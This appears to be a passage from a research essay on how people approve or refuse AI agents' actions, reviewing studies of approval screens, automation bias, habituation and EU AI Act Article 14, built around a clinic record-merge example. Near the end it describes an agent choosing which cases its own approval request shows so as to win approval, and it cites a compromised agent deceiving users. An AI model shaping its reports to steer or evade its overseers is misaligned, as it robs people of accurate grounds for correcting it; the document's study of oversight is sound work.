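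Construal-level theory could also explain this result, because "maximize profit" is a more abstract description of the task than a list of six rules. To separate the effect of abstraction from that of deniability, researchers could tell people exactly what the machine would report at each setting of the dial. The goal would be just as abstract, but people could no longer claim they didn't know what would happen.

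Cheating on a die roll takes money only from the researchers, so die-roll tasks measure honesty rather than harm weight (w). A later experiment used a tax game in which cheating took money from the Red Cross. It also compared machines with human agents, both instructed in ordinary language. Participants told machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. In the die-roll version, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked human agents to.

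Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". But if people ask human agents to cheat nearly as often, much of that distance comes from delegating at all. Machines differed more in how they responded. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, although the humans lost money by refusing. Delegating to a machine can therefore remove a person who might have said no. (The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.)

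These results apply to the practice manager when she gives the agent its task. Telling it to tidy the database and save as many hours as possible is similar to setting the dial. Once the agent asks to merge 4,000 specific records, the action is explicit, and approving it is closer to writing a rule. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about vague goals than about approval screens.

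### Responsibility with one option left

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied people who supervise a machine while a second system narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. A simulated AI system greyed out any of the six possible actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

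Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the other groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ detectably, so even one real alternative seems to have preserved people's sense of responsibility.

It is less clear whether participants with one option shifted blame to the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants considered the AI, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change.

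The one-option group also decided faster and more accurately, which was almost inevitable because the system always left the correct action available. This gave the group little opportunity to be careless, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible take less care. Participants could reject every option, but that wouldn't have saved the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. An approval prompt also offers a single action, but refusing it usually prevents the harm.

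Outside observers also consider what the user specified when they judge such cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. When the user had specified both the goal and the means, participants thought the user was better able than the AI to foresee the outcome.

### What reviewers see and what they miss

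People supervising AI may wrongly approve requests because they give little weight to harm, or because missing information makes it harder to tell good requests from bad. Counting wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately helps to distinguish these causes, as it does with content moderators.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, counted both in a test of four approval screens. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

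Eighty volunteers, 20 for each screen, judged 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Sensitivity | Lean towards approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
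| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns come from applying signal detection theory to the totals for each screen. If H is the share of harmful requests that people refused, F is the share of harmless ones they refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

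sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

lean towards approval = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A sensitivity of 0 would mean reviewers couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A lean of 0 would mean they made both errors equally often.

Fuller screens helped reviewers tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as we would expect if the shorter screens had left out important facts. They also made reviewers more willing to refuse in general. Giving more weight to harm would have that effect, but so would a stronger suspicion that something was wrong, which is a change in p. In a study where half of all requests are harmful, reviewers would naturally become more suspicious as they read the details.

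The two fullest screens contained the same facts. One was a log that listed events in order, while the other highlighted the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. After adjustment, reviewers who saw the combined effect approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 out of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

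Summaries can also direct attention to the wrong thing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people check an agent's answers to research questions using three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

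The team then added the checklist to the agent's full log and compared it with the ordinary log, using 12 new participants. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%. Judging by the published averages, this improvement came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. When they missed one, they were more confident with the checklist (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), perhaps because it put green ticks beside requirements that the agent had assessed as met.

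Another display saved time. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about a coding agent's work in an average of 44.0 seconds with a visual display of its steps and 99.7 seconds with the raw log. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), two of six people found a particular error when they saw an agent's work as a workflow, and nobody found it in the chat record. These groups were too small to show how much the workflow helped.

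Overseers can also set rules in advance instead of reviewing each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved every action individually. A second group saw only the actions an AI reviewer passed on to them. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

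The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on each action individually and 54% for those with an AI reviewer. Few of their rules were permissive, though, with only 10 of the 140 set to "allow" and 114 set to "ask". When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time, while those who decided on each action let through 40%.

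People became lenient when they faced a concrete request, not when they set rules in advance, perhaps because having set a rule made them feel that they had already exercised control. This suggests that thinking abstractly and in advance did not make them careless. However, the three designs differed in several ways, and Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment.

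### Approval rates and planted dangers

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is higher than the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because plans show more and come up less often, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger.

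By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

Experience changes how people supervise the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

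These users may have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of their attention. They may also have become more comfortable changing the settings, a possibility Anthropic raises in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who had bad experiences early may never have reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how many dangerous commands get through, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 13.6% refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

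Anthropic published these figures while making the automated check the default, so it had a stake in the result. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no projects of their own to lose. Still, they missed about six out of seven dangerous commands, so ordinary users would miss many even if they were several times more careful.

### Distance and its rivals

Several explanations could account for careless approval, and each predicts a different pattern:

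| Explanation | Pattern that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Distance lowers harm weight | People approve more when the victims are further away, although they estimate the same risk |
| Automation bias | People check the same work less when they think an AI produced it, or when the system has been reliable |
| Habituation | People miss more after a long run of harmless prompts, and recover after a break or a change in the prompt's appearance |
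| Time pressure | People miss less when they have longer to decide |
| Missing information | People miss less once the screen supplies the relevant fact |
| Shared responsibility | People approve more when they think that someone or something else is also checking |

Missing information is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% as the screen added details, the restriction and the log. Real prompts often lack such facts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, a prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had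 turned on automatic approval, so a better prompt wouldn't have helped.

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports habituation, in which people gradually stop reading the prompts, although tiredness could also explain it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

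In Yan's study, people who approved every action saw 18 prompts, compared with an average of 10.9 for those who set rules, yet they blocked more of the unrequested actions. This is a reason not to blame the number of prompts alone, though 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to set in.

The best recent evidence on automation bias comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 programmers working with a coding agent. When the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, the programmers fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

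One success is hardly enough to produce habituation, so a quick return of trust is a better explanation. The figure of 1 in 11 comes from only six people, though, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. (The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.)

In 34 of the 43 cases where the programmers failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They apparently believed the code worked, which points to an error in p rather than a low w. Confidence in a system can also help an attacker. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

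But neither study had people check identical work that they believed a human had done. People also overlook mistakes in a colleague's work, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the carelessness is specific to AI.

Most of the evidence on time pressure is self-reported. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A student in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews said they accepted lower-quality work when rushing. In their main study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that more time would have helped, because finding and fixing a defect takes time. Testing the effect of time pressure would require assigning deadlines at random, which none of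 these studies did.

The effect of shared responsibility is also hard to isolate. The drone experiment shows that people feel less responsible when a system leaves them no choice, but not that they become careless. In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer passed all seven unrequested actions on to participants, who could have taken this as a warning. They approved 46% of these actions, compared with 40% among people without an AI reviewer. They may have assumed that the reviewer had already stopped anything serious, but a difference this small could easily be chance. A better test would show everyone the same request and tell half that a second person will check it.

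None of these experiments varied how far the victims were from the reviewer, and often there was no distant victim. In Yan's simulation, for example, the agent spent the user's money and read the user's messages, and participants played the user, the person who stood to be harmed. More than a third of those who approved each action individually still let the agent read the user's private messages, so careless approval evidently doesn't require a distant victim.

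Every loss in these studies was imaginary, and construal-level theory also treats hypothetical events as psychologically distant. This might help explain why people were careless overall, but it can't explain the differences between screens or between early and late prompts, because the losses were equally imaginary in each case.

### Same facts, different wording

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers of an AI agent identical facts and varied only how concretely the screen described them. Hossain and colleagues came closest, but their best screen differed from the log by connecting events that reviewers would otherwise have had to connect themselves. It could therefore have improved their understanding without changing how concretely they thought or how much weight they gave to harm.

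The clinic merge could provide a cleaner test. Every participant would first read the same explanation of what happens when the agent combines two people's records. Half would then read on the approval screen that 20 merges "will produce inaccurate medication data", and the other half would read that 20 patients "will have someone else's tablets on their list". Before deciding, everyone would estimate how many patients would be harmed and how badly. If the two groups' estimates matched but the second group refused more often, the concrete wording would probably have increased the weight they gave to harm.

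The test should also include a merge that is worth approving, for example one that saves the same $3,000 of staff time but has an expected harm of $800. Anyone who refused it because of the harm would be giving that harm a weight of at least 3.75. Without this second merge, researchers couldn't tell whether concrete wording corrects underweighting or just makes people refuse more often.

The same pairs of descriptions could also be given to AI reviewers, which increasingly make these decisions. The nearest evidence is a comparison Anthropic ran while developing its automated check. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. When the model could also see the agent's messages and the results of those actions, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves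 less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The comparison did not test abstract wording, because the longer record also contained more information.

The AI reviewer's remaining mistakes don't look like underweighting of harm either. It missed 17% of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

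## What the evidence supports in interface design

Designers can probably help overseers more by supplying missing facts than by making the people affected feel closer. Screens that showed more information improved decisions in an experiment on AI agents, while names, faces and charts designed to humanise data have had small effects or none on how much people help strangers. The table lists the main options, ordered roughly by strength of evidence.

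| Option | Route to a bad approval it could block | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences and number of people affected, beside the benefit | Screen omits the harm; overseer thinks it unlikely | One small experiment on AI agents | Slower review, more harmless requests refused |
| Adjustable detail | Screen omits the harm | Content moderation experiment | Overseers may not open it |
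| Preview of irreversible effects | Screen omits the harm | Incident reports | Covers only effects that software can predict |
| Sample of raw cases | Screen omits the harm; overseer thinks it unlikely | Mostly statistical reasoning | Rare errors need large samples |
| Written answer about who could be harmed | Overseer does not look; screen omits the harm | Indirect | Time, stock answers |
| Contact with people affected, reminders of past failures | Overseer gives harm too little weight | Indirect | Time, privacy |
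| Names, faces or stories | Overseer gives harm too little weight | Small effects or none, except in catching mix-ups | Privacy, prejudice, distress |

None of this evidence measured harm weight (w) in people overseeing AI.

### Consequences beside the benefit

When a request describes only the task and what it will save, the practice manager has to think of the bad merges herself. If the request also states that about 20 patients will end up with someone else's medication on their lists, she no longer has to, and she can correct her estimate if she thought such errors were rarer. This helps even if she doesn't come to care more about the patients.

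The closest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who tested four approval screens. Approvals of harmful requests fell by more than half, mostly because the fuller screens added facts. The experiment didn't test whether showing the number of people affected helps, so the case for showing it rests partly on common sense. The manager needs the rate (1 in 200) to compare this merge with others, and the count (20 patients) to see how much harm it could do.

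Somebody has to measure those numbers first. Suppose staff checked 600 merges from an earlier batch and found three wrong ones. That gives the 0.5% error rate, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or from 4 to 58 patients among the 4,000. A manager who counts harm in full should refuse if she expects eight or more bad merges, so the interval includes numbers at which she should approve. She can't see this if the screen shows only "20". Checking 600 merges by hand would take nine hours at the speed assumed earlier. If nobody has done it, the screen should show the error rate as unknown.

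A preview shows the result of an action before it happens, such as which files will disappear or what a patient's medication list will contain. In about 11% of the reported cases of agents damaging people's files, a prompt had shown the command but not its effect. A preview might have helped in those cases if the users had read it.

Previews help least when the harm happens outside the computer. Software can show the merged list but not the tablets a patient will take because of it. It may be better to keep the action reversible for longer, for example by having a pharmacist check each merged list before anyone prescribes from it. Unlike a display, this would reduce the harm from an error (c) even if the manager approved without reading anything.

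### Raw cases and adjustable detail

An overseer can check whether a summary is true by opening a few of the cases behind it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, one participant could have looked at the shopping cart and seen that the agent had added two items instead of three.

Small samples are much worse at revealing rare errors. If the manager opens 20 of the 4,000 proposed merges at random, she has only about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one. She would need to open about 560 for a 95% chance. After seeing 20 clean merges, she could even wrongly conclude that the agent never makes mistakes, although an error rate as high as 14% could plausibly produce the same result.

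A reviewer would find errors sooner by opening the pairs the agent is least sure about. But that sample would overstate the error rate, so the screen should keep it separate from any estimate of how common errors are.

People who try overseeing an AI system often ask for this kind of sorting. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers. Most began by regrading every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and later called this inefficient. The participants then designed better interfaces on paper, some of which sorted answers by the AI's confidence or put borderline fails in a separate area. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests to avoid going back to grading.

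The researchers drew up 12 design considerations from these workshops, including helping overseers see how their work affects other people. They warn that a stronger connection to those people could also overload an overseer who finds her responsibilities hard to fulfil. The study recorded what participants wanted and how they felt, but not how many wrong marks they caught, so it offers ideas but no evidence that any of them work.

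Adjustable detail, which lets the overseer decide how much to see, worked well for the content moderators who could hover over a blurred image to reveal part of it. But those moderators knew the blur was hiding something. An overseer who reads a fluent summary may see no reason to open the details, just as the radiologist at Emory never opened the photograph that would have revealed a misfiled X-ray. Any fact that could change the decision should therefore be visible from the start.

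Overseers can also decide in advance when they want detail. Baum and colleagues propose that people set rules and values before an agent starts work, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The practice manager might ask to see every merge that involves a blood thinner and let the agent handle the rest. She would then face fewer prompts and might read them more carefully. But the proposal is a philosophical argument, and in Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who judged each action.

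### Names, faces and humanised data

Research on identified victims gives little reason to expect that showing names, faces and stories will make overseers give more weight to harm. Researchers who study charts have found similar results.

Some designers replace bars and dots with human figures or details about individuals, a style called anthropographics. Boy and colleagues (2017), in *Showing People Behind Data*, compared such graphics with standard charts in stories about human rights and found no clear gain in empathy or willingness to help. Morais and colleagues (2021), in *Can Anthropographics Promote Prosociality?*, reviewed the earlier experiments and ran two larger ones. Participants saw either a plain bar chart or a detailed display of individuals, then divided hypothetical money. The detailed display had a small effect at best, although it combined several design features chosen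 to maximize its effect. These studies tested choices about helping people, so the results may not apply exactly to approving a risky action.

A small effect on w would rarely change an approval. In the experiments with blurred faces, hiding a partner's face made people about 15% more selfish. Suppose that adding patients' faces to the screen raised w by 15%. The manager should refuse the merge if w is above 0.375, so the faces would change her decision only if her w started between about 0.33 and 0.375.

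Photographs are more useful when they help identify someone. For example, patient photographs helped clinicians enter fewer orders in the wrong patient's record. David Hofmann, who studied safety in airports, oil rigs and hospitals with Affinito and colleagues, recommends patient photographs because they remind a radiologist that there is a person "at the other end", but the evidence for that benefit is much weaker.

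### Written questions

Before accepting an approval, an interface could require the overseer to write down who might be harmed. She would have to pause and look for harms not shown on the screen. But she could not supply facts she has no way of knowing, such as the error rate.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried a much longer version of this with groups. In the first of three pilots, 13 employees of a company in Milan spent half a day considering a virtual assistant the company was developing. Each wrote down possible risks and chose the most important, then did the same for recommendations. They read their notes aloud without comment, and each picked a recommendation someone else had made. Small groups then drew up shortlists. The other pilots, with 20 people at an AI ethics workshop and 15 university students, left out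 the final stage.

The employees rated their comfort at 4.8 out of 5 and fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. But the pilot studies had no comparison group and didn't test the decisions people made while supervising an AI system, so they can't show that the exercises improve oversight.

Employees whose company was building the tool worried about particular problems, such as conflicting or out-of-date documents. Workshop participants who considered a fictional tutoring tool tended to write stock phrases like "checking for bias". An approval screen should therefore probably ask about the specific action ("Which patients could end up with the wrong tablets?") rather than about ethical risks in general.

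A question that takes 30 seconds to answer would add 20 minutes to a day with 40 requests, and by the end of the day the manager might be tired of it and typing "none" each time. It makes more sense to ask it only for rare requests with high stakes.

### Contact and reminders

Meeting the people affected might raise w through the direct link, since contact mattered more than physical distance in the experiments on harming victims. But in those experiments, participants were in the same room as the victim while the harm seemed to be happening. An occasional visit to a clinic is a much weaker form of contact.

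In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months as it helped 159 students on a university statistics course. The tutors read anonymised conversations and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. One said tutors could get the impression that they "don't actually care" about the students.

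After two months the researchers added six features, including a way to send messages to students. Because the students were anonymous and couldn't reply, the messages created little connection, though some tutors used them to correct specific problems. In the final questionnaire, seven of the eight tutors rated the task's connection to other people the same as before or lower. The researchers suggest that a new feature that let tutors share conversations with each other made them notice how little contact the task involved.

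The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and the study measured their experience of the work, not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes or took potential harm more seriously.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that they had made opposite criticisms in different conversations. The researchers conclude that an interface can make such disagreements visible, but that somebody has to decide on the standard. The same is true at the clinic, where a screen can show the manager that the merge saves 60 hours of work but produces 20 mixed medication lists. The people who run the clinics still have to decide what risk to patients they will accept.

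Hofmann also suggests reminding people of past failures. Canadian engineering graduates receive an iron ring, a tradition that began after a bridge collapsed in Quebec in 1907 and killed 75 workers. He also recommends video links for people who monitor oil rigs from far away. These recommendations have not been tested. The students who watched the ladybug machine over a video link still killed more ladybugs than those in the room.

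Reminders can also fail to address the real problem. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, engineers raised concerns about damage to its wing, and the inquiry found that managers had underestimated those concerns. A memento of an earlier disaster might have made the managers more receptive, but a screen showing the engineers' objection beside the decision would have been a more direct remedy.

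### Three versions of the clinic's approval screen

The first version resembles many current prompts:

> Merge 4,000 duplicate patient records. Saves 60 hours of staff time.

The second adds counted consequences:

> This action would merge 4,000 patient records that appear to be duplicates, saving 60 hours of staff time ($3,000). About 20 of the merges (1 in 200) would combine the records of two different people and mix their medication lists, though the number could be from 4 to 58. Staff would catch many of these errors, but a few could cause serious harm. Restoring the records would not undo a dose a patient has already taken.

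The third has the same text, followed by the three wrong merges that staff found in the earlier batch:

Two women are named Maria Lopez, one born in 1951 and the other in 1984, and the younger woman's medication list gained a blood thinner. David Chen and his son David live at the same address, and the son's list gained his father's heart tablets. Two men are named John Murphy, one born on 3 May 1960 and the other on 5 March 1960, and each man's list gained the other's insulin dose.

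The manager approves when the benefit is greater than w × p × N × c, and each version affects different parts of that formula:

| Version | Error rate (p) | Cost per error (c) | Harm weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line summary | She has to guess, or never considers it | She has to guess | No expected change |
| Counted consequences | 0.5%, with a range | Described in general terms | Little or no expected change |
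| Three wrong merges added | 0.5%, but vivid cases may make errors seem more common | Easier to picture | Might rise slightly |

All three versions include the benefit and the number of records (N). The second also includes most of what the first leaves out, so a manager who believes the second version will approve only if her w is below 0.375.

The third version may help mainly by revealing a pattern in the errors, rather than by changing how she feels about Maria Lopez. All three wrong merges involve people with different birth dates, so she could tell the agent to skip any pair whose dates don't match. Suppose this removes 400 pairs, including 18 of the 20 bad merges. The remaining 3,600 merges would save 54 hours, worth $2,700, and the two remaining errors would have an expected cost of $800. She could then count the harm in full and still approve the merge. Three cases are weak evidence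 for a new rule, so somebody should check that it works before the agent proceeds.

### When vivid detail backfires

Vivid cases can make an overseer overestimate how common errors are. If the examples made the manager think errors were twice as common as they are, she would estimate the harm at $16,000 instead of $8,000 and would still be right to refuse the original merge. But after the fix, someone who overestimated the error rate fourfold would refuse a merge that was worth approving.

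Concern for visible people can also distort what an overseer looks for. One of the experts who checked the AI's exam marks focused on answers with full marks, because that seemed the most efficient way to find undeserved points, but felt bad about taking points away. Another focused on saving students from unfair fails and reasoned that extra points don't hurt a student. Both were thinking about the student in front of them, not about others who rely on accurate grades.

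The third clinic screen has the same bias, because it shows patients whom a bad merge would harm but none whom a good merge would help. A good merge could, for example, keep a doctor from missing an allergy recorded only in a patient's duplicate file. A fair screen would also state the expected harm of leaving the duplicates alone, and if it shows individual patients, it should include some of both kinds.

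More information also leads to more refusals and slower reviews. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that people make mistakes at the rates Hossain and colleagues found. Replacing the short description with the screen organised around the consequence would stop about three more harmful requests. It would also cause about 58 more refusals of harmless ones and add nearly five hours of reading. That is worthwhile if a harmful request could poison a patient, but probably not if it could only misplace a file. (Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. People who rarely see a harmful one would probably be less suspicious, so they might refuse less often in both cases.)

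Privacy is a further reason to limit detail. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues point out that bringing tutors closer to students makes individual students more visible to them. The practice manager doesn't need to know that the Maria Lopez who takes a blood thinner lives on her street. The screen could hide the names and show only that the names match and the birth dates don't. This would also spare her distressing details that don't help with the decision, which matters for someone who reviews cases all day.

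The most serious objection applies when the agent writes its own approval request, because it can choose which cases to show. It could pick three mix-ups that involve only vitamins, or add a story about a patient who nearly died because of a duplicate record. If training rewards an agent when people approve its requests, it may learn to write persuasive ones without planning to deceive anyone. Overseers can't be relied on to notice, since fewer than one in ten participants in Li and colleagues' study realised that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

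If the agent controls what the screen shows, adding detail could give it more ways to influence the decision. Separate software should therefore choose the cases at random and insert them into a fixed template that the agent can't edit. The error rate should also come from checks the agent doesn't control.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

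- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For certain biometric systems, at least two people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

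The article is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But the abilities it lists concern the system and its output, and it doesn't explicitly require an interface to show who could be harmed or how many. It also doesn't mention psychological distance. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and its drafting history does little to explain why.

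Adding psychological distance to the list of biases would probably achieve little. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily correct it, as Small and colleagues found when they taught donors about the bias towards identified victims. Their finding is also a reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias will do much by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers have to enable this awareness, but the bias arises in the workplaces of the organisations that use the system, where other people set the workload and deadlines.

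Article 14 does not apply yet. It takes effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses the Act lists in areas such as education and asylum, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the original deadlines, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

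Those standards could specify what an oversight interface must display. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on how people work with AI. A testable requirement will be hard to write, however, because there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). Many approval screens will also fall outside the rules. The European Commission has estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and an agent that tidies a clinic's records might not count as high-risk.
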